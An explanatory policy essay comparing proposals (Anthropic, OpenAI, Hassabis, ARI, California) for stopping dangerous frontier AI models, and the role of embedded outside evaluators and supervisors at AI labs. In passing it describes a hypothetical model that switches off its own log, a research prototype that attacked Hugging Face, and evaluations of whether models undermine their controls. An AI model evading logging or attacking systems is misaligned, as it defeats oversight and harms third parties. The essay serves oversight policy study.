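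The FAA certifies a new type of airliner before any airline can carry passengers in it, a process that can take years. Anthropic (2026) set out a looser procedure in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which accompanied the essay. The rules would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The developer would test its own models, publish a risk report at least every six months and engage an independent evaluator to review it. A federal agency would read the results, and it could act in four situations:

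- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards switched on.

The agency could then seek a fine or bar the developer from deploying more models until it had corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict access to a model already in use.

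This procedure doesn't require Northmoor to wait for approval, so it could release the model on 1 June. The agency could act if the evaluator concluded that the log fault created a significant risk of catastrophe. But if the evaluator called the risk moderate, the agency might have to accept that, even if its own scientists disagreed. Under one safeguard Anthropic suggests, the agency could act only on the four listed violations, never on its own view of the danger. This would protect a company from a hostile official, but it would give the real authority to the evaluator, which Northmoor would normally have chosen. Anthropic calls this problem "evaluator shopping" and suggests assigning evaluators at random when the stakes are high.

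Another suggested safeguard would require the agency to seek any remedy in court. If danger were imminent, the agency could impose a remedy provisionally, but it would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it.

Anthropic offers all these powers as options that lawmakers can combine, and says they could start with a lighter version. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) therefore overstated how firm the plan is when it reported that Amodei wanted an agency able to block releases from its first day. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October is narrower still. Officials would have to show an imminent threat of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage, whereas under the June plan a missing evaluation could have been enough to hold back a company's next model.

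Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. The thresholds exempt small companies, which partly answers this criticism. But a rival that grew past them would have to build a compliance department just as it became a serious competitor, while Anthropic would already have one.

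### An evaluator that cannot block

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days before Amodei's essay, says that no single company should decide the pace of AI development. It recommends that Congress make CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, permanent. Once the centre had enough staff and computers, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release, so every release decision would still rest with the company.

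Northmoor would submit its model, and CAISI would report the log fault and perhaps recommend a repair. Northmoor would have to publish the findings and its response, but could then release the model unrepaired on 1 June, because CAISI would have no power to override the decision. Publication would still make some difference, since a court or a customer could later ask why Northmoor had ignored a written warning, and nobody could hide the failed tests in an annex.

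CAISI would also have a deadline. If it missed the deadline because it lacked people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. If five developers submitted models in the same month and CAISI could finish only three evaluations in time, two models would reach the public untested by the government. OpenAI reasonably worries that a slow agency could delay a harmless model by doing nothing. A short automatic extension would address much of that worry without letting developers release models that CAISI had not finished testing.

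The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that most of what OpenAI's scheme needs does not exist yet, including the thresholds and the organisations that would do the assessments. Policymakers, rather than OpenAI, would have to do much of the work of creating them. The same objection applies to Anthropic's plan, which depends just as heavily on evaluators. Anthropic concedes that a mature supply of evaluators does not exist.

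### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that almost every American brokerage firm dealing with the public must join and help fund. It inspects its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees it.

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a similar body for AI in July. Developers would provide most of the money to pay for first-rate scientists and large amounts of computing power. The body would set the tests together with federal agencies and national laboratories, and update them perhaps every three months. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US.

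In the voluntary stage, Northmoor could submit its model in early May, learn about the fault and release it anyway. This stage would add little to the president's voluntary scheme from June, which has the same 30-day limit. In the compulsory stage, a failed test would keep the model off the American market. This would be a licensing requirement, and no other federal plan described here requires a pass before release. Hassabis's proposal could therefore end up stricter than Amodei's, despite its reputation as the softer alternative.

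The timing of the second stage matters, but Hassabis did not say when it would begin or who would decide. He also did not mention appeals or models that a company uses only internally. TechCentral reported that independent experts would hold a majority on the board, but Hassabis promised only that it would include some, along with representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use.

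A compulsory body would probably need a new law. According to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations like FINRA, and Bloomberg reported that the SEC would oversee the AI body too. The SEC's expertise is in finance, so it would struggle to tell whether the body had properly tested AI models for biological weapons risks.

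A private body may also be unable to act alone in an emergency. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC could review the decision. The court found that the Constitution probably does not let a private organisation use that power without government review. If other courts took the same view, an AI standards body would need an official to approve any urgent ban, and the idea would lose some of the speed that makes it attractive.

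Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among all the leading developers if the danger becomes serious enough. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes this as one of the body's two main tasks, along with screening models. Unlike a ban on a single model, a slowdown would also address the race between developers. It is unclear whether the body could order a slowdown or only help companies agree on one.

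The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the proposal within about a day. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, is more sceptical of voluntary schemes. According to TechCentral, he said that voluntary compliance makes the result "only a suggestion, not a standard", and warned that a process limited to the companies would solve their problems while letting governments appear to act.

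### An order that lasts 72 hours

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is the federal plan with the broadest power to stop a developer. It would let a few senior officials, in offices that the law would name, temporarily halt a model's development, internal use or release. They could also order particular safeguards or recall a model from service.

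Such an order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did ask, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case on a fast timetable, but would lapse if the court had not ruled by a fixed date. The court could uphold the order only if there was substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The losing side could appeal.

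In the Fable case, the controls lasted 18 days without a ruling from any judge. Under ARI's plan, the government would have had to go to court with its evidence by the Monday after Lutnick's Friday letter. It might still have won, because "substantial evidence" in American administrative law usually means enough for a reasonable person to accept a conclusion, which is less than showing that the conclusion is probably right. But officials would have had to tell a judge what they knew about the jailbreak and whether anyone had compared Fable with older models.

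The emergency order probably would not help with Northmoor's log fault, which is worrying but not an imminent disaster. ARI has a slower method for such cases. Each developer would have to publish a safety framework that met federal minimum standards and stated what conditions would make the developer stop. If Northmoor and the government's examiners disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, Northmoor would have to hold the model back until they resolved the disagreement. Doubt would count against the company, as it did at Peach Bottom. This rule could matter more than the emergency order because it would apply to ordinary suspicions. But ARI sets no deadline for settling a dispute, so a stubborn examiner could hold up a safe model for months.

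ARI defines "deployment" to include internal use because, it argues, models can become dangerously capable before the public sees them. Its order could have covered the research prototype that attacked Hugging Face, if officials had known about it in time. To help officials learn of such cases, developers would report every three months on how much of their AI research was being done by AI, and within four business days of any significant change. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

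### California's emergency shutdown

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required large developers to have outside audits and a "kill switch" for their models. He reconsidered after the cyberattacks of summer 2026. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to recommend, among other things, how to require a kill switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state's Government Operations Agency prepared the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with the emergency services office and four outside experts. The report is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it two days later.

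The report recommends both of the things people call a "kill switch". Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down (technical control), and state officials would gain the legal authority to order a shutdown (part of institutional control).

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the second power in the most detail. Officials would need "compelling evidence" of either an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control. UA.News, a Ukrainian outlet, was retelling a story by Turkey's Anadolu Agency, so a statute might well use a different phrase. The wording will matter because a judge might read "compelling" as stricter than ARI's "substantial". An official who thought a catastrophe 20% likely might then feel unable to act, though a stop could be worthwhile at 5%. The loss-of-control condition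 is easier to meet because it requires strong evidence of a risk, and officials can have strong evidence that a 20% risk exists.

The company would normally get a chance to act first. CalMatters reported that the power would apply when developers refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. An order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it and ask a judge to suspend it while the challenge was pending. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. After every order, the emergency services office would investigate what had happened, identify lessons and update its safety guidance.

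The inquiry is a useful addition because it would record stops that turned out to be unnecessary as well as those that worked. But it would take place only after an order was issued. If officials considered an order and decided against it, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse, nobody would have to investigate unless something later went wrong.

California and ARI also differ on what happens when a court is slow. Under ARI's plan, the government has to start the case, and the government's order lapses if the judge takes too long. In California, the developer would have to start the case, and the order would continue until a judge suspended it or officials lifted it. A developer with good lawyers would go to court within hours either way, but the difference would matter if the evidence were so technical that a judge needed weeks to understand it. A harmless model would then stay offline under California's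 rule, while ARI's might let a dangerous one return to service.

Northmoor's fault fits California's rule better than ARI's emergency order, because a model that switches off its own log could plausibly create a serious risk of losing control. Officials would still have to ask Northmoor to fix the fault first, and the least restrictive measure might be to keep the model away from tasks where it could reach the log.

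The new power would have been less useful in the Hugging Face incident. For two months OpenAI failed to understand what its agents were doing, rather than refusing to stop them, and the state knew nothing. The report's plan to cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours would help only after a company had recognised an incident as critical. The independent testing it proposes during training and development might have caught the problem sooner.

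According to Random Lengths News, Newsom's advisers also want the state to be able to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Such a limit would restrict how a company develops its models, even if it never released one. It would be hard to define because engineers at every large developer already use AI to write code.

None of these proposals is law. The state legislature can take up bills when it returns on 7 December. Newsom is about to leave office, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's law on catastrophic AI risk, has won a seat in Congress and says he will introduce AI safety legislation there.

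### The commission that never reached the ballot

A proposed California ballot initiative, 25-0034, would have created a much stronger regulator. Alexander Oldham filed it on 1 December 2025. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) describes a California AI Safety Commission with seven appointed members. Large AI companies would have had to register, have their safety plans certified every year and notify the commission before expanding their systems' capabilities.

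The commission could have delayed an expansion in limited circumstances and issued emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm. *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), the California Attorney General's official summary of the measure, gives an inadequate safety plan as the ground for limiting an expansion. The developer had to report a new ability rather than a new product, so the commission might have learned of Northmoor's model months before its release.

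A company could have faced penalties of up to 20% of its Californian revenue for some violations, and some executives could have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Certain deliberate offences would have carried prison sentences of two to six years. Companies would have funded the commission, mainly through an annual charge of up to 0.5% of their Californian revenue. If Northmoor earned $2 billion in the state, it would have paid up to $10 million a year.

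The initiative was withdrawn before it reached a vote. It needed 546,651 valid signatures, and its supporters could start collecting them on 5 February 2026. According to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*, it was withdrawn three weeks later, on 26 February. The withdrawal doesn't show how Californians would have voted.

| Proposal | Who holds the power | What it could stop | Trigger | Speed | Review | Funding | Internal deployment |
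|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | A federal agency, perhaps through a court | Further releases; in extreme cases, access to a current model | A missing or poor evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | As fast as a lawsuit, or faster in an imminent danger | Fast court review | Not specified for the agency | In risk reports, but a ban might not cover it |
| Hassabis, July | An industry-funded standards body | At first nothing; later, release in the US | Failing the body's tests | Up to 30 days for a review | Not specified | Mostly developers | Not mentioned |
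| OpenAI, June | No one; CAISI advises | Nothing | None | An evaluation before a legal deadline | Not applicable | Congress | Outside assessments only |
| ARI, August | Named senior federal officials | Development, internal use, release or continued operation | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm | Immediate | The government must go to court within 72 hours | Dedicated federal funding | Covered |
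| California's report, November | State officials | Operation of a dangerous model | "Compelling evidence" of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, after the company refuses to act | Immediate | The developer can go to court | Not specified for the shutdown power | Probably covered |
| Initiative 25-0034, withdrawn | A seven-member state commission | An expansion of a system's abilities | An inadequate safety plan, or imminent catastrophic harm | Advance notice, plus emergency orders | Courts | Fees on developers | Probably covered |

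### An agency or an industry body?

Hassabis argues for a body like FINRA mainly because testing frontier models takes scarce scientists and a lot of computing power. Developers can afford both, while government pay scales make the scientists hard to hire. But a government agency can charge the companies it regulates. The NRC recovers most of its budget from fees on its licensees, and initiative 25-0034 would have funded its commission similarly. Congress could also exempt an agency from normal pay rules, and OpenAI asks Congress to give CAISI flexible hiring powers. There is therefore a stronger case for industry funding than for industry seats on the board.

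A private body may still be better at revising its tests every few months, since federal agencies often need more than a year to change a rule. ARI accounts for this by proposing that private verifiers could eventually do some of the testing, while only the government could set the standards or impose a binding consequence. This arrangement seems better for stop orders in particular, because an official who halts a product worth billions has to answer to a court and a legislature, and the product's competitors should have no vote on the decision.

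A statutory agency is not enough by itself. The FAA had all the legal power it needed over the 737 MAX, but Boeing's own employees did much of the checking. An AI agency that relied on developers' tests, as it partly would under Anthropic's plan, could have the same weakness.

### Washington or Sacramento?

OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on frontier risks once a federal system covers those risks. It argues that one set of rules gives companies certainty, and that only the federal government has classified intelligence and specialists in nuclear and biological weapons. But the federal evaluator OpenAI proposes could not block a release, so overriding state laws might remove a Californian shutdown power without creating a federal one.

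Anthropic proposes that Congress override state laws only if the federal system is at least as demanding as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework, and only on the same narrow subjects. Under ARI's proposal, a company that meets a federal duty could skip an equivalent or weaker state duty, but states could still impose stronger ones.

The practical argument for state action is that Congress may not act. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. California can also reach the people who make the decisions at several of the largest developers, because those companies have their headquarters there.

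A Californian shutdown order would probably switch a model off in Texas and France too, where people have no vote in California. The companies would surely argue in court that one state may not regulate the whole country. They could also leave, and the Legislative Analyst's Office warned that initiative 25-0034 might lead companies to change their research and investment in the state. The risk of losing thousands of well-paid AI jobs may be enough to make California hesitate to use its power.

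If the federal government and a state both had a shutdown power, each might wait for the other. A federal statute could reduce that danger by making one agency responsible for acting and letting a state step in if the agency had not decided within, say, 48 hours.

### The company or the model?

Every plan also has to define which developers it covers, and the definitions differ. Hassabis's plan covers a developer once its model scores highly enough on the standards body's tests. Anthropic and ARI combine a measure of computing power with a measure of the company's size. Initiative 25-0034 put more weight on the company, including its valuation and the capital it had raised.

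Suppose a start-up spends $90 million in total and uses 2 × 10^25 calculations to produce a model as good as the leaders'. Hassabis's rules would cover it, but Anthropic's and ARI's would not, because the company is too small. Suppose instead that a large company spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research and trains a mediocre model with 5 × 10^25 calculations. Anthropic's rules would cover it, but Hassabis's and ARI's would not. ARI's threshold is 10^26 calculations, twice what the company used. Computing power becomes a worse guide as developers learn to do more with less of it, and both Anthropic and ARI say that measures of ability may have to replace it.

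A test of ability can be run only once the model exists, and by then thieves could steal it or staff could be using it. A rule about the company applies before training starts, which supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument that the law should regulate large developers as companies, at least for training and internal use. A rule about the model works better for a start-up with an unexpectedly capable model, so a sensible law would probably cover a developer if either the company or its model met the relevant test.

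The choice also affects what a stop order does. An order against one model is narrow, but a company could evade it by making small changes and presenting the result as a new model. Anthropic's proposed ban on further releases avoids this because it applies to the whole company until the violation is corrected. But in Northmoor's case, the ban could leave the faulty model in use and block the repaired version, unless the agency accepted that version as the correction.

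### The case against a central regulator

Amodei raises two objections to his own proposal. The first is the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information they need for complicated decisions. The second is the Collingridge dilemma: people can seldom foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He thinks these were good reasons in 2023 and 2024 to ask only for transparency, but are weaker now that models have shown they can find serious flaws in software. He still expects the form of the dangers to keep changing.

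Amodei also complains in his essay that new medicines typically spend seven to eight years going through regulators in the US and Europe, and he wants those regulators to speed up. A critic could fairly ask why an AI agency would not become just as slow. Amodei answers that he worries more about regulation delaying AI's uses, such as new drugs, than about it delaying AI itself. That is a judgement about which mistake does more harm, and someone who expected the next model to produce a cure quickly could reasonably disagree.

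OpenAI objects to a "single institutional gatekeeper". If one agency's tests miss a danger, every model that passes them may share the flaw, and developers will design their models to pass. A single agency is also a single target for political pressure. Independent testers with different methods would make a shared flaw less likely, and none of the plans would prevent a developer from hiring them. They would do little about political pressure, because whoever decides whether to stop a model when the testers disagree could still be pressured.

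The government can intervene even without a new regulator, however. The Commerce Department switched off Fable without one, and ARI claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria. TechCentral points out that Hassabis's body would leave the export-control power in place, so officials could ignore the body's verdict. The same is true of the other plans unless Congress limits the older power when it creates the new one. Otherwise, a developer could pass every test and still have its model blocked.

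### What could an international body order?

None of these plans would let an international body stop a model. OpenAI wants the AI safety institutes of democratic countries to develop shared tests and coordinate their response to serious incidents. Over time, the institutes might help governments check whether other countries were applying agreed safeguards. Hassabis hopes the American body he proposes will lead to shared international standards, and he would have it apply its tests to foreign models sold in the US. He does not explain how it would make a Chinese developer submit a model. Several Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

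International bodies rarely give orders to companies in any industry. The IAEA cannot close a nuclear plant, for instance, so it relies on national regulators. The United Nations Security Council can issue orders that bind governments, but the US and China, home to most of the leading developers, can each veto them.

Wheeler points to two bodies that have had influence without such powers: the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. He credits their success to real penalties for countries and banks that did not comply. When the Task Force blacklists a country, banks elsewhere become wary of its money. An AI body could similarly publish a list of developers that failed or refused its tests, and its member governments could agree to keep those developers out of their markets and deny them advanced chips. Stop orders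 would still come from national governments, so a developer whose government refused to join could continue training as long as it had enough chips and customers at home.

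## Should outsiders working inside the laboratory be able to stop it?

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By late November both companies had let outsiders in, though on very different terms. Neither company has announced that any of these people can stop a training run, an internal test or a release.

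### Auditors, evaluators and supervisors

Anthropic calls its outsiders evaluators, OpenAI calls them assessors, and the White House Accord allows either an auditor or an evaluator to do the same job. It is useful to distinguish these terms because an outsider working inside the laboratory might have any of three quite different roles.

| | Auditor | Evaluator | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Records that support the company's claims | Models and records that the developer agrees to open | Anything relevant, usually by legal right |
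| Timing | After the events, at fixed intervals | Around a release, or during an agreed project | Continuous |
| Usual source of pay | The company | The company, grants or donations | Taxes or a compulsory levy |
| Power | Refuse to sign | Report, and publish if the contract allows it | Question, warn, and give or obtain an order |

At Northmoor, an auditor reviewing the year's safety reports might have found the four failed tests in the annex, but only months after the launch. An evaluator whose contract covered only biological weapons might never have seen them. A supervisor who read the test results every week could have asked the head of testing why he thought the failures were minor and, if his answer was poor, tried to delay the release.

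### What Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed

Anthropic has given the most access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

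Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing what the redaction covers. These terms followed difficult negotiations. Days before the October announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted considerable control over what outsiders published because they feared losing trade secrets.

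Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest tier and needs the company's permission to publish.

OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four organisations will each do a different job:

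- Apollo Research will send six people for four months, to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.
- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed in its largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Transluce will spend six weeks judging whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

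The limits at OpenAI are tighter than at Anthropic. Apollo can examine code, training data and unfinished models, but only for the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, and Apollo can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also withhold or redact information, though not merely because it is unfavourable.

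*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses that, in return, Apollo can explain publicly what it was unable to examine. If OpenAI refuses to confirm an employee's statement, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce has a more serious restriction, because it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

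Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves each member of the outside teams and the staff they meet. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but finds them well short of Altman's promise. The projects are brief, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also called the plan a retreat from the promise.

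They are right about the promise. No employee has to agree in advance which questions to ask. But the terms are better than those of OpenAI's pilot in July and August, when the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for three weeks. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI escorted both researchers on site. They gave the company a 61-page report, published only a broad summary, and could not independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted.

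An evaluator's warning could still lead to a stop if it reached someone with the power to order one, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but nobody would have to act on it. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report had relied on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the sample and the questions were too weak to show much about the overall risk. Anthropic was free to disagree and carry on. But it did not punish METR for the criticism, since five months later it gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator.

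### The case for a supervisor

Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervision has three features that Anthropic's plan lacks. A bank cannot stop paying a supervisor it disagrees with. The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and both sides know the next step in advance. The supervisor can also act, for instance by freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

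The proposal would add these features to the access that evaluators already have. All participating laboratories would pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to pay the supervisors. A supervisor with a concern would first raise it with a designated senior manager at the laboratory. If that did not settle the matter, it would go to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. At Northmoor, where the next board meeting was five weeks away, the directors would have had to meet early or let the matter pass to the independent body.

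The final step on this route would give a supervisor the power to stop the few actions on a published list, such as starting a very large training run. The supervisor could not use this power to change a product's price or rewrite its code. Each laboratory would also publish a map of who holds each power and who can override them.

A contract would come first, partly because legislation is slow. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the New York clearing house as a precedent. Banks used this association to settle payments with each other before the US had a central bank. When rumours spread about a member, the association examined it, published the result, and suspended or expelled it if it failed the examination. Supervision by law came later. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect. Membership was valuable to a bank, whereas a developer expelled from a supervision scheme would lose little unless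 its customers, insurers or suppliers of computing power cared.

Peter Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025) makes the case for a public supervisor from the start. By supervision Wills means that a government gives its staff both the power to gather information and considerable discretion over how to use it. He accepts that this is risky, since supervisors can hold real power with limited accountability. He would therefore allow supervision only under three conditions:

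- No other kind of regulation can achieve the aim.
- The aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion.
- Supervision could actually achieve it.

Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The argument for the first is about information. If the law requires 500 specified tests, a developer can train its model to pass them, and the tests will be out of date within months. A supervisor can ask for another test that the developer hasn't trained the model to pass. The greatest dangers may also arise between releases, while a company uses its newest model to build the next one, so an inspection tied to a launch would come too late. Few companies work at the frontier, so it is affordable to assign a team to each.

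His third condition is the hardest to satisfy. Bank supervisors have a long tradition and agreed measures of risk, such as the amount of capital a bank holds, and they still did too little at Credit Suisse. Nobody has a comparable measure of how safe a frontier model is. This makes discretion more useful, because fixed rules would rely on poor measures, but it also makes it easier for companies to dispute a supervisor's decisions. Wills would let supervisors forbid, delay, modify or undo a model's deployment, so they would have to defend their judgement in court fairly often.

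### How inspectors work inside nuclear plants and banks

The NRC has stationed resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each. Federal rules require the plant's owner to give them office space and immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Amodei promised the same kind of access, but a plant's owner cannot withdraw it or negotiate its scope. The rules also forbid the owner's staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The inspectors work for the NRC, which normally moves them to another site within seven years.

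A resident inspector from the NRC cannot order a nuclear plant to shut down. Inspectors report to a regional office, and a senior official decides whether to issue an order, as Victor Stello did at Peach Bottom. The NRC had resident inspectors at Peach Bottom, but it learned about the sleeping operators from a tip. At Davis-Besse, its inspectors saw the boric acid but didn't recognise what it might mean. On-site inspectors therefore miss some problems, and a whistleblower or a specialist elsewhere may be just as important.

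Large American banks get bigger teams. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest banking groups. These supervisors read daily and weekly reports, meet managers at every level, and ask how bank staff became comfortable with a decision. Another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), keeps staff permanently at the offices of the biggest banks. British supervisors generally work from their own offices, which suggests that being based at the bank matters less than having the right to see documents and question people.

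Bank examiners write up problems that the bank must fix and can recommend further action, but their agency issues the strongest orders. It can issue a temporary cease-and-desist order, which takes effect as soon as the bank receives it. The bank then has ten days to ask a federal court to set the order aside.

In both industries, the people who know the company best collect the evidence, and somebody further away decides whether to compel it to act. This slows the decision, and a warning can lose its urgency on the way up. But an official who doesn't work alongside the company's staff every day should find it easier to refuse them. The same division would work at an AI laboratory if the person outside could be reached at any hour. OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is false, and a supervisor who needed a week to obtain an order would be too slow for that kind of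 emergency.

### Who appoints, pays and dismisses the checker

Employee-level access does not make a checker independent. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had staff working permanently inside the headquarters of Enron, an energy company that hid large debts from its investors. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other work. Some Andersen partners expected the total to reach $100 million a year.

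Carl Bass, an expert on accounting standards at Andersen, objected to several of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off its Enron work. Enron went bankrupt that December. Andersen collapsed the next year, after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

Enron could not dismiss Bass, but it could threaten to take its business elsewhere, and his employer took him off Enron work. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the case to argue that a supervisor's independence depends on who can dismiss them and who pays their pension. They also cite NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks any software whose failure could kill astronauts.

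| Checker | Who appoints it | Who pays | Who can end its work | Can it get the company stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andersen at Enron | Enron | Enron | Enron | No, but it could refuse to sign the accounts |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, though developers supply access and computing | Probably either side | No |
| NRC resident inspector | The NRC | Mostly nuclear operators, through compulsory fees | The NRC | Yes, through senior officials |
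| Supervisor proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues | An independent body | Laboratories, through a common fund | The independent body | Yes, for a short list of actions |

The nuclear operators' fees show that a company's money only becomes a problem when the company can stop paying. METR goes further by taking no compensation for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models.

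METR still needs the companies to let it in. Jefferson Public Radio reported that one of its staff, Rif Saurous, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the work continues. The admission is credible because METR gains nothing by making it. The pressure might lead an evaluator to describe a problem as "worth monitoring" when "serious" would be more accurate, even if it led no one to hide a disaster. Nobody outside could detect the understatement.

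The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to thezvi. Goodfire reportedly declined, to its credit, but a company that might sell itself to the laboratory it examines has a reason to please it.

### California's rules for outside verifiers

California has begun to regulate AI auditors and verifiers. AB 1405 deals with a public registry of AI auditors, and SB 813 with standards for independent verifiers of AI systems. Governor Newsom has accelerated the state's work on both. A registry gives people somewhere to report a dishonest auditor, and standards make it harder for a developer to hire an incompetent one, but neither gives auditors or verifiers any power over the developer.

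An early version of SB 813 would have let a developer sued over harm caused by its model cite a private organisation's certification of that model in its defence. This would have encouraged developers to submit to verification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, and it would have let them use approval as an excuse for harm.

Newsom's expert panel recommended stronger rules in November, under which the state would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or technical skill. The panel also asked the state to consider assigning evaluators to developers instead of letting developers choose their own. Assignment would remove most of the soft pressure that Saurous described, because a developer could not deny METR its next job over a harsh report. A developer might still be slow to answer questions from an evaluator it disliked, so evaluators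 would also need a legal right of access. Leicht, in *send them in*, similarly wants the federal government to secure evaluators' access to the laboratories.

### What could go wrong with a supervisor

Supervisors who work beside a company's staff for years may come to see things as the company does, and some will hope for a job there. This problem, known as capture, is more dangerous under supervision than under a fixed rule because a supervisor can be lenient without breaking any law. Much of the work is also confidential, so people outside the process seldom notice.

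The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hired Carmen Segarra to examine Goldman Sachs and dismissed her in 2012, after about seven months. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding that Goldman had no proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed said it had dismissed her for poor performance, and courts rejected her lawsuit without a trial. If she was right, legal powers and pay from outside Goldman were not enough to protect her independence, because the pressure came from her own employer.

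Wills lists several remedies that bank and nuclear regulators have tried, including rotating supervisors at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining a company they supervised, having outsiders review their work, and examining the same question at several companies at once. The last seems especially useful for AI, because a supervisor who sees how three laboratories handle deleted logs will notice if one is unusually lax.

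The drawback of rotation is that a new supervisor might need a year to understand a laboratory's systems, and after five years those systems would be very different. AI supervisors may need to overlap with their successors for longer than bank examiners do.

Developers worry more about leaks. An evaluator might take a training method to a rival, and the methods that companies most want to protect are often the ones that matter for judging a risk. To prevent leaks, Anthropic keeps model architecture off limits, and OpenAI controls devices and publication. A public supervisor could offer a stronger guarantee, because a federal official who reveals trade secrets can go to prison. But secrecy can also protect the company from embarrassment. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had allegedly shared information improperly while working with outsiders on safety. Whether or not the dismissals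 were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell Apollo.

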